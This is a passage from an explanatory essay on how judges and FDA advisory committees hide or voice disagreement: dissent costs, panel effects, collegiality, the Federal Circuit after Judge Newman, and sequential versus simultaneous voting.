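Fischman attributes the difference to judges deferring more readily when less is at stake for the law. The sex discrimination opinions were all published, so they bound later panels. The court left 92% of its asylum decisions unpublished, and those had little effect beyond the applicant's own case, though the stakes for the applicant were enormous. Fischman notes that Posner had described "leisure-seeking" judges who let a determined colleague have her way.

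### What the published version adds

The journal version, *Estimating Preferences of Circuit Judges* (Fischman, 2011), again reports 95% unanimity. Its model fits the votes substantially better than one in which judges vote as they think. Fischman also finds that roughly half the asylum cases could have come out differently before another panel.

That half measures something different from the half in which judges disagreed at the outset. It must include many claims that most panels would refuse and a few would grant, because a second panel would not decide half the cases differently. The panels granted asylum in only 18% of cases. Even if they had decided at random at that rate, a second decision would differ from the first only 30% of the time (2 × 0.18 × 0.82). In the working paper, the most sympathetic panel had an estimated 85% chance of favouring asylum in a random case, while more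 than 100 panels had a chance below 1%.

Hangartner and colleagues estimated that a second panel of the Swiss asylum court would decide differently 8.4% of the time. Such a disagreement does not show which panel was wrong. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, treats inconsistency between judges and judicial error as separate things to measure.

The 49%, the 20% and the two separate costs are working-paper estimates. The split between *c_d* and *c_m* calls for particular caution, because Fischman and Law list only one parameter for the cost of dissent in their 2009 description of the model. Hangartner and colleagues likewise describe the 2011 model as having a cost for the judge whose vote differs from the others'. The finding that lone judges often gave way is therefore better supported than the estimate that majorities gave way in 13% of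 cases.

### How one judge changes a panel's decisions

A *panel effect* occurs when a judge's vote depends on who sits with her. In 1998, Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller offered a well-known explanation, comparing a judge outnumbered by ideological opponents to a whistleblower. Suppose two liberal judges sit with a conservative one, below a conservative higher court. If the two stretch the law to reach a liberal result, their colleague can write a dissent that draws the higher court's attention. The threat of a dissent may be enough to restrain them, and then she has no reason to write one.

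The whistleblower needs to use this power sparingly. A higher court notices dissents because they are rare, and it will soon ignore a judge who dissents from everything she dislikes. Judges therefore have a reason to save their dissents even if writing one takes no effort.

In *The Interplay of Ideological Diversity, Dissents, and Discretionary Review*, Beim and Kastellec looked for these effects in 1,412 death penalty cases from 1983 to 2012. They took every case with a dissent, every case that the full circuit reheard and a random sample of the rest, and weighted the results to correct for the sampling. The table shows how often each kind of panel gave the prisoner any relief. It also shows how often the judge from the other party dissented when the decision went against her side's usual view and when it went with it.

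| Panel | Granted relief | Lone judge dissented when the decision went against her side | Lone judge dissented when it went her side's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Democratic appointees | 51% | | |
| Two Democratic, one Republican | 31% | 24% | 0.4% |
| One Democratic, two Republican | 22% | 12% | 0.7% |
| Three Republican appointees | 15% | | |

Adding one Republican appointee to two Democratic appointees was associated with 20 fewer grants of relief per 100 cases. She would have dissented in about eight of those 100 cases, so counting only her dissents would miss most of the difference her presence made.

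It is less clear that the two Democratic appointees gave way to her. Judges from the same party don't always agree, and when two split, the third has the deciding vote. Suppose Democratic appointees each favour relief in half of cases and Republican appointees in a quarter, and each judge's view is independent of the others'. Majority voting would then produce relief in 50%, 38%, 25% and 16% of cases on panels with three, two, one and no Democratic appointees. These rates are close to the real ones, even though the example assumes that no majority gives way to the third judge.

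This is an extreme assumption, since judges reading the same file surely agree more often than they would by chance, and the more they agree, the less often the third vote decides the case. It also implies that mixed panels split in about 70% of cases, while Beim and Kastellec's regression puts dissents on those panels at about 15%. So the death penalty figures are strong evidence that dissents understate disagreement. They are weaker evidence that lone judges won over majorities, because some of the gap in outcomes may come from ordinary majority votes in which the losing judge didn't record a dissent.

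Beim and Kastellec show that the whistleblower's threat is credible. Full circuits reheard fewer than 1% of unanimous decisions, compared with 17% of those where a judge dissented in the direction expected from her party. Rehearing was more likely when the full court was likely to agree with the dissenter. In circuits with a Republican majority, the estimated chance of a rehearing was 26% when a judge dissented from a grant of relief and 12% when a judge dissented from a denial.

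By the same logic, a lone Republican appointee should have influenced her panels more than a lone Democratic one, because the Supreme Court and most of the circuits hearing these cases leaned conservative. In the estimates, adding a lone Republican changed the predicted rate of relief by 16 percentage points, compared with 9 for a lone Democrat, but the difference could be due to chance.

Fear of review also explains the asylum results poorly. Nobody was likely to review an unpublished asylum decision, and in the death penalty data the full circuits did not rehear a single unpublished case. If majorities gave way mainly to avoid a reversal, *c_m* should have been larger in the published sex discrimination cases than in the asylum cases, but Fischman found that it was smaller. The wish to avoid extra work or a quarrel fits the asylum cases better.

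Panel effects may also have nothing to do with threats. *In Pursuit of Quality* (McCloud, 2025) reviews the competing explanations, including Cass Sunstein's suggestion that like-minded judges push each other towards more extreme decisions. On that view, a judge with a different outlook prevents this. The 51% for panels of three Democratic appointees would then be unusually high, and the 31% would be closer to their individual views.

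### Could persuasion produce the same votes?

A judge at −1.0 who votes with colleagues at 0.5 and 2.0 may do so because they persuaded her. Asylum cases depend on detailed facts, so one judge can easily notice something that another missed.

In Fischman's model, judges' private views are fixed before they vote, and anything that makes their votes more alike counts as a cost of dissent. Hangartner and colleagues accordingly call the cost "a catch-all term for panel effects". Some of the 20% of votes that changed could have changed for good reasons.

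Iaryczower and colleagues modeled judges who share information before they vote. They found that the voting data were consistent with more than one set of values for the judges' preferences and the quality of their information.

McCloud recounts that Fischman later reanalysed eleven studies of panel effects, asking how a judge's vote changed with her colleagues' votes instead of with their party, sex or race. Each colleague's vote made her about 40 percentage points more likely to vote the same way, and the effect was much the same across areas of law. If judges mainly learned from colleagues with special knowledge or experience, we would expect the effect to be larger in some areas than in others. A general pull towards agreement fits this result more easily, though herding would produce such a pull, as would the cost of dissent.

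Data from the Swiss court suggest that herding plays some part. The judge chairing the panel could depart from its middle view in an estimated 66% of cases when she was in the more experienced half of judges, and in 31% when she was not. Revising a senior judge's draft takes no more work than revising a junior's, so effort probably doesn't explain the difference. Colleagues may have trusted a senior judge's reading of the file more, or been more reluctant to oppose her. The estimates are rough, and the probability that seniority raises the chair's influence at all is 92%.

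Judges sometimes give way without being persuaded, as Ginsburg's unconvinced but silent colleagues on the D.C. Circuit did. We can't tell from votes alone how much of the Ninth Circuit's hidden disagreement was of this kind. A court could find out by having each judge write down her view privately before the panel confers and again afterwards. If her private view had changed, the drawbacks of dissenting publicly would not explain why she gave way.

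### How much rests on the model's assumptions

Fischman's model fits the asylum votes much better than a model that uses only the judges' appointing party. Fischman and Law found that the average probability of a pro-asylum vote under Fischman's model was 21.5 percentage points higher for votes cast for asylum than for votes cast against it. The gap under the party model was 5.4 points. But Fischman's model has 79 adjustable values and the party model has three, and both were tested on the votes used to fit them, so the better fit is only weak evidence that the costs of dissent explain the votes.

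#### One dimension

The model gives each judge a single position, from hostile to sympathetic. A judge might be generous about what counts as persecution but strict about whether to believe the applicant, and the model would represent her as a moderate with unpredictable views. This affects the estimate of hidden disagreement, because judges can also be unanimous when a case looks clear to all of them.

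In the asylum estimates, the strength of the case as all judges saw it accounts for about 16% of the variation in a judge's view from one case to the next, and the rest is particular to that judge. In sex discrimination cases, the shared portion is about 88%. Asylum law leaves judges a lot of discretion, but 16% seems low for people reading the same file. If they shared more of their assessment than the model estimates, they probably agreed at the outset in more than 49% of cases.

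Hangartner and colleagues estimate an inconsistency rate of 8.4%, assuming that all the judges would rank the appeals in the same order of strength and differ only over how strong an appeal must be to succeed. If the judges' rankings were unrelated, the rate would be 26.9%. The researchers could not determine from joint decisions alone which rate was nearer the truth, though they think it is the lower one.

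The margins of error are probably also too narrow, because Fischman's calculation treats each case as separate evidence. A Ninth Circuit panel might hear up to 50 asylum appeals together, many by applicants from the same country, and 50 similar cases before the same three judges provide less evidence than 50 cases before different panels.

#### The order of voting

Real judges discuss a case, hint at how they will vote and can change their minds before the decision is final. In Fischman's model, they instead cast irrevocable votes in a random order, so that the model predicts a single result for each panel and voting order. This means some minority judges prevail only because they vote first. On a panel with judges at −1.0, 0.5 and 1.0, for example, nobody would dissent, and the minority view would prevail a third of the time. If real panels like this one simply followed the majority, the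 minority view would never prevail.

In 13.3% of cases, two judges gave way to one. That figure includes these lucky wins as well as the cases a lone judge won by being ready to dissent, so it is best read as an upper estimate of how often the threat of dissent decided an asylum case.

Who goes first seems to matter in practice. In autumn 2007, the same three Swiss judges heard appeals from two men who had fled Guinea and had no identity papers. In September, with a judge from the centre-right Free Democratic Party in the chair, they upheld the first man's rejection. In October, with a centrist Christian Democrat in the chair, they sent the second man's case back for reconsideration. The chair drafts first, so the order in the model reflects how the panel works, though the two cases may have differed in ways the files don't reveal.

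#### The same cost for every judge

The model assigns every judge the same *c_d*. Yet two judges filed a fifth of the D.C. Circuit's dissents over 18 years, which suggests that some people find dissent much easier than others do. If Reinhardt found it easy, his 62% voting record was already close to his real views, and correcting it to 92% for an average judge's reluctance would make him look too extreme. For a judge who is unusually reluctant to dissent, the same correction would be too small and would make her look more moderate than she is.

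The cost of dissent may also depend on who else is on the panel. A judge might dissent more readily from a visitor she will never sit with again than from a colleague she has lunch with every day. Fischman estimates one average cost for the court, though its members may have had quite different reasons for not dissenting. He suggests extending the model to let the cost vary between judges, cases and circuits.

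## Judges who work closely together, and the Federal Circuit without its most frequent dissenter

Judges on the same US appeals court often work far apart. Most keep an office in their home city and travel to hear cases, so a judge may see one colleague every day and another only when they share a panel. If dissent damages goodwill, it should do more damage between colleagues who see each other constantly. Judges' addresses and years of service give a fair idea of who those colleagues are.

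### Sharing a courthouse

Much of the analysis in *The Elevator Effect* (2023) rests on the federal appeals courts' published search-and-seizure decisions from 1953 to 2010. Judges tend to divide along political lines in this area of law. The political scientists Morgan Hazelton, Rachael Hinkle and Michael Nelson wrote the book. They also interviewed seven appeals judges and nine former law clerks, according to the ABA Journal's *How collegiality can influence judicial decisions*.

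Hinkle, Hazelton and Nelson measure contact between a judge and the judge who wrote the majority opinion in three ways: whether the two work in the same city, how long they have served together, and how likely they are to share their next panel. In *Legal scholarship highlight*, a 2017 summary of the research, they report that judges dissented less when they had more contact, on all three measures.

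The estimates for time served together are the easiest to interpret. An appeals judge who has served with the author for about as long as any pair does is 3 percentage points less likely to dissent than one who has just met him. Only a little over 7% of the appeals cases had a dissent, so this is a large difference. The Supreme Court figure is 5 points, against dissents in 21% of cases. The ABA Journal gives the example of William Rehnquist and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, political opposites who spent just over a decade together on the Supreme Court. Rehnquist dissented from 47% of Ginsburg's majority opinions in their first two years and 19% in their last two, while her rate against him fell from 40% to 27%. (The 2017 summary has smaller falls, from 41% to 24% and from 36% to 25%.)

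On the appeals courts, contact reduces dissent most between judges who would otherwise disagree most. Political distance between two judges normally predicts dissent, but Hinkle and colleagues found that it was not a significant predictor when the judges worked in the same city. On the Supreme Court, by contrast, time together reduced dissent about equally between allies and opponents.

It is less clear that sharing a building reduces dissent on average. The 2017 summary says that it does, but the ABA Journal's account of the book says that the overall rate of separate opinions is the same whether or not judges share a courthouse. If the ABA Journal's account is right, like-minded judges who share a courthouse may even dissent from each other a little more than those who don't, which would offset the restraint between judges with opposing views.

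Judges aren't assigned to cities at random, either, so two judges in one city may have picked up the same local habits as lawyers, before they worked together. Precedent complicates the effect of time together. After 20 years a judge has already lost many of her arguments with a colleague, and the published rulings bind her in the next case however she feels about him.

Some older evidence comes from the Supreme Court. Between 1815 and 1830, Chief Justice John Marshall arranged for the justices to live in the same boardinghouse during the court's term. Dissenting votes dropped markedly in 1816. They jumped again in 1830, the last year the justices lived together, so the rise began before they moved out.

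#### Awkwardness or information

Hinkle and colleagues offer two reasons why contact might reduce dissent. A judge may sign an opinion she dislikes because the social consequences of dissenting are too serious. Or she may persuade her colleague to change the opinion because she has learned which arguments sway him.

Some evidence on tone fits the social explanation. Judges who dissent from a political opponent use an estimated 8.3 fewer negative emotional words if the two work in the same building. They are also less likely to end with a blunt "I dissent" rather than "I respectfully dissent" if they expect to serve together for more years.

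The same researchers' work on trial judges suggests the opposite. *Appeals Judges Only Rely on Ideology When Reviewing Judges They Don’t Know*, on the Journal of Politics blog, reports that when an appeals judge and a trial judge work in different courthouses, the chance that the appeals judge votes to reverse is under 10% for a ruling that suits the appeals judge's politics and as high as 25% for one that does not. When they share a courthouse, the chance stays near 15% regardless of politics.

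Appeals judges reversed more of the neighbours' rulings they would be expected to like. If contact only made it awkward to overrule a neighbour, they would have reversed fewer of their neighbours' rulings of every kind. The researchers' explanation is that an appeals judge learns which trial judges are careful and relies on that instead of on politics. This is good evidence that contact can inform judges as well as inhibit them, though reversing a trial judge is different from dissenting against a colleague on one's own panel.

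### Who gives way

Research on the appeals courts suggests that an organisation may not get more objections by appointing someone with strong views. Chen, Michaeli and Spiro (2016), in *Ideological Perfectionism*, studied 293,868 decisions from 1950 to 2007. They gave each judge a political score based on the president and senators behind her appointment, and measured how far it was from the average score of the judges she could sit with.

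A given judge was more likely to dissent when she was further from the middle member of her panel. When judges are compared with one another, however, those about halfway between the centre and the extremes dissented most. The most extreme judges dissented rarely, even though they are outnumbered most often. Similarly, moderately liberal and moderately conservative judges voted along political lines, while the votes of the most extreme judges showed little political lean.

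Chen and colleagues explain this with a model in which signing a few objectionable opinions feels almost as bad as signing many. Suppose signing unwelcome opinions burdens a judge by the square root of their number, and each dissent burdens her by 0.3. A moderate judge who meets four such opinions in a year has a total burden of 2.0 if she signs them all and 1.2 if she dissents from them all, so she dissents. An extreme judge meets 16. Her burden is 4.0 if she signs them all and 4.8 if she dissents from them all, so she signs. Dissenting from half of them would raise it to about 5.2, because she would bear the burden of eight dissents and still feel compromised. If the burden of signing instead rose by 1 with every opinion, both judges would always dissent.

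The claim that extreme judges dissent *least* comes from the raw averages, where the drop is steeper for liberals than for conservatives. In the draft's main regression, the dissent rate peaks at a distance of 0.6 from the centre, where it is 1.2 percentage points higher than for a judge at the centre. At 0.8, about as far out as judges go, it is still 1.1 points higher, so the curve barely turns down. A curve this simple could miss a sharp drop at the ends, and the researchers report that the hill shape also appears with more flexible curves. Still, the safer conclusion is that extreme judges dissent no more than moderate ones although they disagree more, which means that a smaller share of their disagreements become dissents.

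The political scores could also mislead, because they describe the politicians who chose a judge better than they describe the judge. Some judges with extreme scores are surely moderates, and such errors would flatten the curve but wouldn't easily make it fall. The published version, *Non-confrontational extremists* (Chen, Michaeli and Spiro, 2023), considers many other mechanisms and keeps the same explanation.

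The unusual pattern in the votes depends on how far a judge is from her colleagues politically. It disappeared when the researchers used her political score alone, without comparing her with her court. By inference, a company that puts one determined sceptic on a release committee of enthusiasts may get fewer objections than it hoped for, because she will disagree so often that objecting every time would exhaust both her and her colleagues. Adding a second sceptic or choosing members whose doubts are more moderate would make the sceptic less of an outlier.

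### The Federal Circuit after Judge Newman

Pauline Newman did not follow this pattern. (She is not the Newman who defended the Second Circuit against the study of its caseload.) She sat on the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, the only appeals court that rules on patents, so a dissent there is often the only formal sign that a point of patent law is in dispute. She wrote more than 300 dissents in precedential cases (those that bind later panels) over her last two decades of hearing appeals.

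In March 2023 the court's chief judge opened proceedings over whether health problems were keeping Newman from managing her work. Newman refused medical examinations and called the investigation unlawful. That September the court's judicial council suspended her from new cases, and it has renewed the suspension each year. The council renewed it in 2025 because she had failed to cooperate with the investigation, according to a decision published by U.S. Courts (2026). She has not sat on a panel since March 2023.

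In *Federal Circuit Dissent Rates Collapse After Newman's Removal*, Crouch (2026) counted dissents in almost 5,000 precedential opinions from 2004 to early 2026. From 2005 to 2022, an average of about 19% of opinions had a dissent. The rate fell to 10% in 2023 and 6% in 2024, and was lower still in 2025.

Much of the fall in the court's dissent rate is due to the loss of Newman's panels. She wrote about 70% of the dissents on those panels, and the next most frequent dissenter, Judge Dyk, wrote about a third as many as she did. In 2009, 40% of her panels had a dissent, compared with 10% of the others. While she served, panels without her had a dissent in over 12% of cases, so the court's rate should have settled near 12% if her colleagues had carried on as before. It settled near 6%, so removing her panels accounts for about 7 points of the 13-point fall and something else accounts for the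 other 6.

The court issued roughly 225 precedential opinions a year over the period, so at that pace the unexplained 6 points come to only 13 or 14 dissents a year, or about one for each judge. The 12% benchmark may also be too high, because it averages over nearly two decades, including 2011 to 2013, when more than a quarter of all opinions had a dissent. In quiet years the whole court's rate was 13% or 14%, and the rate for panels without Newman must have been lower.

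#### Why did the other judges dissent less?

Crouch suggests several possible causes. Newman's example may have encouraged colleagues to voice their disagreements. The proceedings may have frightened them, though he thinks this unlikely. He thinks it more likely that the judges who voted to suspend her wanted to present a united front. The court also has new judges, who may agree with each other more. The law may have settled, since the years with the most dissents coincided with upheaval over the America Invents Act, a major patent statute, and over which inventions qualify for a patent. Many of those questions now have answers. The mix of cases may also have changed. The table gives a pattern one might look for under each explanation.

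| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Loss of Newman's example | Judges who had often sat with her changed most |
| Fear after the proceedings | Judges who had dissented often before 2023 changed most |
| A united front | Judges who voted for the suspension changed, and later arrivals did not |
| New judges | Judges who served before and after 2023 dissent as often as they used to |
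| Settled law | The decline began before 2023 and is largest in the areas that were once unsettled |
| Different cases | The decline shrinks in a comparison of similar cases |

Crouch's yearly rates can't separate these explanations, because Newman left, the proceedings began and her colleagues had to take a position on them within a few months. The dissent rate on panels without her was already down to 6% in 2023, but most of that year came after March, so this doesn't show that the decline started earlier. It would be hard to separate the first three explanations even with judge-by-judge figures, because many of the same judges sat with Newman, dissented before 2023 and voted on her suspension. There is also no other patent appeals court to use as a comparison for what would have happened to the dissent rate had she stayed.

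The D.C. Circuit offers a rough comparison. After its two most frequent dissenters left, the other judges dissented about as often as before. So losing a frequent dissenter doesn't always make the remaining judges dissent less, which counts a little against the first explanation. But this is only one other court, and its two dissenters left without a public fight.

Newman's case may yet provide better evidence. In October 2026 Chief Justice John Roberts ordered the investigation transferred to another court, as Law360's *Uncertainty Surrounds Judge Newman's 11th Circ. Transfer* reported. If she returned and her colleagues began to dissent more on panels without her, settled law and new judges would look like weaker explanations. It would still be unclear how much of the increase came from her example and how much from the end of their fear.

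It is hard to say how much patent law loses with fewer dissents. Crouch cites a tribute by the law professor Rochelle Dreyfuss, who counted nine cases that the Supreme Court took after a Newman dissent and found that it agreed with her in eight. That is a good record, but Chen and colleagues put the share of reviewed appeals court decisions that the Supreme Court upholds at 30%, so a judge who dissented in nine typical cases would expect it to agree with her in about six.

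### Persuasion or silence

Harry Edwards, a former chief judge of the D.C. Circuit, would interpret a falling dissent rate differently. In *The Effects of Collegiality on Judicial Decision Making* (2003), he describes collegiality as a process in which judges listen to one another and are willing to change their minds. On his account, judges who trust each other raise their doubts early, and the majority corrects its opinion in response, so no one has a reason to dissent.

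He had seen the alternative when he joined the court in 1980. A liberal colleague greeted him with "Can I count on your vote?" Judges sided with their political camp even in cases with no political content, and they disliked receiving comments on their drafts. Such a court can produce many dissents that reflect little independent judgement, because its members are conforming to a faction. This is a strong reason not to treat the dissent rate as a measure of candour.

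Edwards's critics fear that friends on a court will avoid challenging each other. The law professors William Richman and William Reynolds warned that colleagues could come to feel they owe each other deference, and trade votes without saying so. Edwards answers with research on small groups, which found that people who know each other feel less pressure to conform than strangers, who worry about being accepted. Kellogg Insight's *Bucking the Party Line May Not Be as Perilous as People Think* describes experiments that fit this, in which supporters of US political parties overestimated how harshly fellow supporters would judge them for dissenting, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Colleagues who know each other well should make that mistake less often. But a judge has more to lose by annoying someone she will work with for 20 years than by annoying a stranger in an experiment.

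The 2001 Microsoft antitrust case is the best example for Edwards's view, as described by his former colleague David Tatel in Judicature's *The Architecture of Respect* (2026). After two days of argument, the seven judges disagreed widely, and Tatel thinks a quick decision would probably have produced seven opinions. Edwards, then chief judge, split the opinion into seven parts and assigned each part to a judge he thought could win a majority for it. The judges exchanged enough memos to fill two thick binders, and five months later they issued a unanimous 125-page opinion. The issues had narrowed along the way, so some of the agreement came from leaving questions undecided.

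Other memories from the same conversation give his argument less support. Tatel dissented a third as often in his last ten years as in his first ten, although the cases were no different. He had come to respect his colleagues so much that when he disagreed he sometimes thought "maybe they were right and maybe it wasn't worth a dissent". Thinking they might be right is deference to their judgement, while doubting that a dissent was worth it reflects the cost of dissent. Either could lead him not to dissent without anyone giving him a new reason to agree.

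Thomas Griffith, who joined the court in 2005, wrote five or six dissents in his first year. Senior colleagues kindly told him that "we really don't dissent around here unless it's really a big deal", and advised him to look at the statistics. He never wrote more than one a year in his remaining 14 years. Griffith also remembers months of open-minded argument over hard cases, one of which still ended in a two-to-one vote. Judges on the court evidently faced both persuasion and pressure. Nelson, who co-wrote *The Elevator Effect*, accepts that judges can be too close. He told the Penn Stater's *Judicial Rhetoric* that judges decide best when they know each other well enough to disagree comfortably but don't agree blindly.

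In *Priming Ideology*, Berdejó and Chen (2013) found that dissent rates on the appeals courts double just before presidential elections, and that changes in the cases or the parties don't explain the increase. This suggests that persuasion by the better argument isn't the only reason judges agree, since it wouldn't easily explain why they agree less every four years. Elections may make judges readier to voice disagreements they would otherwise keep to themselves. They may also make judges harder to persuade, since party-line voting doubles too.

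#### Evidence that would tell them apart

Private votes before and after discussion would be the most direct evidence, but without them courts could still check whether a judge's change of mind lasts. Suppose a judge who used to read a rule broadly joins two colleagues in reading it narrowly. If they persuaded her, she should read it narrowly again when she sits with other judges. If she returns to the broad reading, she probably just went along. The test works only for points of law that no binding decision has settled, and it can't detect persuasion about the facts of a single case.

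Draft opinions are another source of evidence, where judges have kept them. If a judge objected and the draft changed to meet her objection, her signature reflects a bargain or real agreement. If the draft stayed the same and no one answered her, it is more likely that she still disagreed but didn't say so publicly.

Neither method shows whether the decisions got better, because an appeal rarely has a known right answer. In AI review, a manager could test this with outputs known to be faulty, though this use is an inference from the court studies. She could plant them in the queues of both reviewers who work closely together and reviewers who hardly meet, then ask each reviewer privately for an opinion before the panel votes. If closeness helps reviewers persuade each other, the close teams should raise fewer objections to sound outputs and still stop the faulty ones. If it keeps them quiet,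 they will approve faulty outputs that most of their members had privately marked as wrong.

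## FDA advisory committees: from voting in turn to voting at once

The court studies compare judges who all vote under much the same rules, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed how its outside advisers vote. Until August 2007, they announced their votes one after another (*sequential voting*). From then on, they all voted before anyone's vote was revealed (*simultaneous voting*). The FDA publishes full transcripts of the meetings, so researchers can compare what advisers said to each other, as well as how they voted, before and after the change.

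### How the committees work and what changed

The FDA decides whether companies may sell new medicines and medical devices in the United States. It can ask a committee of outside experts for advice on difficult decisions. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes the drug committees. A committee normally has 11 members on four-year terms, including a consumer representative and a nonvoting industry representative. The FDA often adds temporary members who know the disease in question. The committee meets in public, usually for a day. It hears from the company, FDA staff and members of the public, then discusses two to six questions, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and votes on some or all of them.

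The votes don't bind the FDA, but it usually follows them. Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou report in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* (Management Science) that the agency followed 81.8% of majority recommendations and 97.4% of unanimous ones. If some members only went along with the others, a unanimous vote could make the FDA more confident than it should be.

Under the old rule, the chair picked a member to start. That member stated a vote and explained it, and then the next member did the same. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) gives an example from a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx. When the chair asked a Dr Katona to vote first on whether the evidence was good enough for approval, Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

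Vioxx's maker withdrew the drug in 2004, and critics accused the FDA of missing its risks. The next year a committee voted narrowly in favour of Vioxx and a similar drug, and it emerged that ten of the 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. According to Urfalino and Costa, critics also suspected that conformity on the committees favoured the industry.

The FDA gave two reasons for the new rule. Early votes might build momentum and sway later ones, especially in front of a passionate audience. Remarks during the vote might also change how later members understood the question. Under the new rule, members vote at the same time, and each member says how she voted and why only after the count. At first they voted by raising their hands, so they could still look at how others were voting. Voting machines replaced the show of hands in 2009.

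### Fewer unanimous votes and broader discussion

Chan and Markou studied 563 meetings on specific drugs and devices from 1999 to 2016, at which committees voted on 1,091 questions. About 45% of the votes were unanimous before committees switched from voting in turn to voting at once, and 26% were unanimous afterward. Some of the drop was associated with other differences, such as the type of product and who sat on the committee. With those held constant, the estimated chance of a unanimous vote fell from 44.5% to 32.1%.

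They also measured how broad each discussion was. Software turned every word in a transcript into a point in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together, and the researchers calculated how spread out the points were. After the change, the variance along each dimension was about 3.3% higher on average. It shrank slightly along the five dimensions with the most variation and grew along 93 of the other 95. Committees may have spent a little less time on the main issues and more on side issues, but this can't be confirmed from the dimensions because they have no plain meaning.

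Speaking time was also more evenly shared under simultaneous voting, and the share of questions that mentioned a committee member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. These changes are modest, but they fit Chan and Markou's explanation that members make less effort when they vote in turn. In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan says that sequential voting "seems to take a bit more effort out of the process". For example, a heart specialist who doesn't follow the statistics in a trial can wait under sequential voting, because the committee's statistician may vote before her and explain his reasons. Under simultaneous voting, she has to ask him during the discussion or vote without knowing.

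Chan and Markou estimate that broader discussion accounts for 52.5% of the fall in unanimous votes that remains after the controls. The rest, which would include any effect of herding (copying earlier votes against one's own judgment), can't be statistically distinguished from zero. They conclude that herding is at best an incomplete explanation. But the margin of error on that remainder is wide enough to include the whole fall, so their data don't rule out herding as the main cause.

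The 52.5% is also uncertain because nobody assigned committees to have broad or narrow discussions. A difficult drug gives members more to discuss and disagree about, so broad discussions would accompany split votes even if neither caused the other. Transcripts also include members' explanations of their votes. If the measure counts those explanations, a split vote alone would make a discussion look broader.

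### Herding or weaker discussion?

Newham and Midjord think the old rule of voting in turn led members to copy each other. In 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs from 1996 to 2014, they found a similar fall in unanimity, from 48% to 29%. After controlling for other factors, they found that a member voting in turn was about six percentage points more likely to vote the same way as the person before her.

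To estimate how much of this was herding, they built a model in which each member has private evidence about the drug. Some members vote on that evidence alone, while others also consider the votes they have heard. Earlier votes sway this second group much as Ann's and Bob's choices swayed Carol, except that a member votes yes only if she is at least 58% sure the drug is good. Suppose the drug is equally likely to be good or bad and each member's evidence is right 80% of the time. (The 80% and the 58% are close to the model's estimates.) A member with unfavourable evidence puts the chance that the drug is good at 20%. If she hears a yes from a colleague who voted on his own evidence alone, her estimate rises to 50%, and she still votes no. A second such yes raises it to 80%, and she votes yes.

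Newham and Midjord estimate that around half the members were willing to be swayed like this, but that only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, or roughly one of the 13 or so votes on each question. The share of herd votes is lower because the first voter has nobody to follow, and a later voter's own evidence often agrees with the votes she has heard or is strong enough to outweigh them.

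One changed vote is often enough to make a panel unanimous. In the simulations, unanimous results rose from 9% under simultaneous voting to 25% under sequential voting when a drug was as likely to be good as bad, and from 28.5% to 42.6% when it was 80% likely to be good. These gaps of 14 to 16 points are most of the 19-point gap in the real votes, even though the model includes no discussion. Chan and Markou, however, attribute about half of a smaller gap to discussion. The two estimates can't simply be added, because each may include part of the other explanation's effect.

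The two explanations make different predictions about the order of voting. If members copied earlier votes, later voters should have conformed more, because they had heard more votes. If the discussion was merely poor, the order shouldn't matter, because everyone heard the same discussion. Newham and Midjord found that being one seat later raised the chance of matching the previous vote by about 0.4 percentage points more under sequential voting than under simultaneous voting. This is consistent with herding, but the result is only weakly significant.

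Their comparison of temporary and standing members is better evidence. Under simultaneous voting, standing members agreed with the majority of those seated ahead of them slightly more often than temporary members did. Under sequential voting, they agreed about four points less often than temporary members. Hearing earlier votes might well affect temporary members more than standing members, but it is not obvious that a poor discussion would. In the model, 55% of temporary members and 38% of standing members took earlier votes into account.

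In the model, newcomers follow earlier votes because they learn from them. But a visiting specialist who has just heard seven colleagues vote yes may also not want to explain to a room full of people why all seven are wrong. Her vote would look the same either way, so the estimate of "around half" may include some members who were avoiding the cost of dissent.

Both studies suggest that familiarity helps. Chan and Markou found that discussions were broader when members had attended more meetings together. This fits Edwards's view that people who know each other feel freer to disagree. However, advisers who meet a few times a year don't depend on each other's goodwill the way judges on a small court do.

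Both explanations are probably partly right. The transcripts are good evidence that discussions changed, and the contrast between newcomers and regulars is hard to explain unless some members followed earlier votes. How much each explanation contributes is much less certain than either 52.5% or 9% suggests.

### Speaking order still matters

With simultaneous voting, members can't see each other's votes before casting their own, but they still speak one at a time beforehand. Broniatowski and Magee (2013), in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, studied meetings with split votes from 1997 to 2005 on the panel that advises on heart and circulation devices. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority. The pattern held under both sequential and simultaneous voting, though the evidence is weaker for simultaneous voting (a p-value of 0.045, compared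 with 0.0058 for sequential voting).

This fits poorly with a simple account of herding, which predicts that the last people to speak or vote will side with the majority. However, the sample covers only one panel and leaves out unanimous votes, where herding would have been complete.

One possible explanation is that early speakers win people over before the late ones get a turn. Suppose the first three speakers on a panel praise a device's short-term results and persuade several colleagues. By the time the ninth speaker raises a problem with long-term safety, those colleagues have made up their minds, and she votes no with one or two others. She spoke freely, but too late for her information to be of much use. Chairs might also tend to seat outsiders at the end of the table, so that voting order reflects who the members are. Newham and Midjord found no link between voting order and characteristics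 such as education or being a standing member, which counts against this second explanation for the drug committees.

If the explanation is right, a secret or simultaneous vote would not be enough to protect the ninth speaker's evidence. The panel would need to collect everyone's written concerns before anyone spoke, or at least vary who speaks first. This inference rests on one panel's seating, and the FDA's 2007 change did not test it.

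### What else could explain the change?

Chan and Markou treat August 2007 as the date when every committee switched. That leaves no group of committees that kept the old rule, so anything else that changed at the FDA around then could have produced the same pattern. The results still hold when they look only at the three years on either side of the change, when they compare meetings with the same chair, and when at least three-quarters of the members had served both before and after. Their yearly figures for the breadth of discussion jump between 2006 and 2008, whereas a slow change in committee culture would have produced a more gradual rise.

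Tighter rules on conflicts of interest came in at about the same time, but they are unlikely to explain why discussions broadened. In the data, committees whose members had larger conflicts had slightly broader discussions, perhaps because those members were the leading specialists, so excluding them should have narrowed the discussions.

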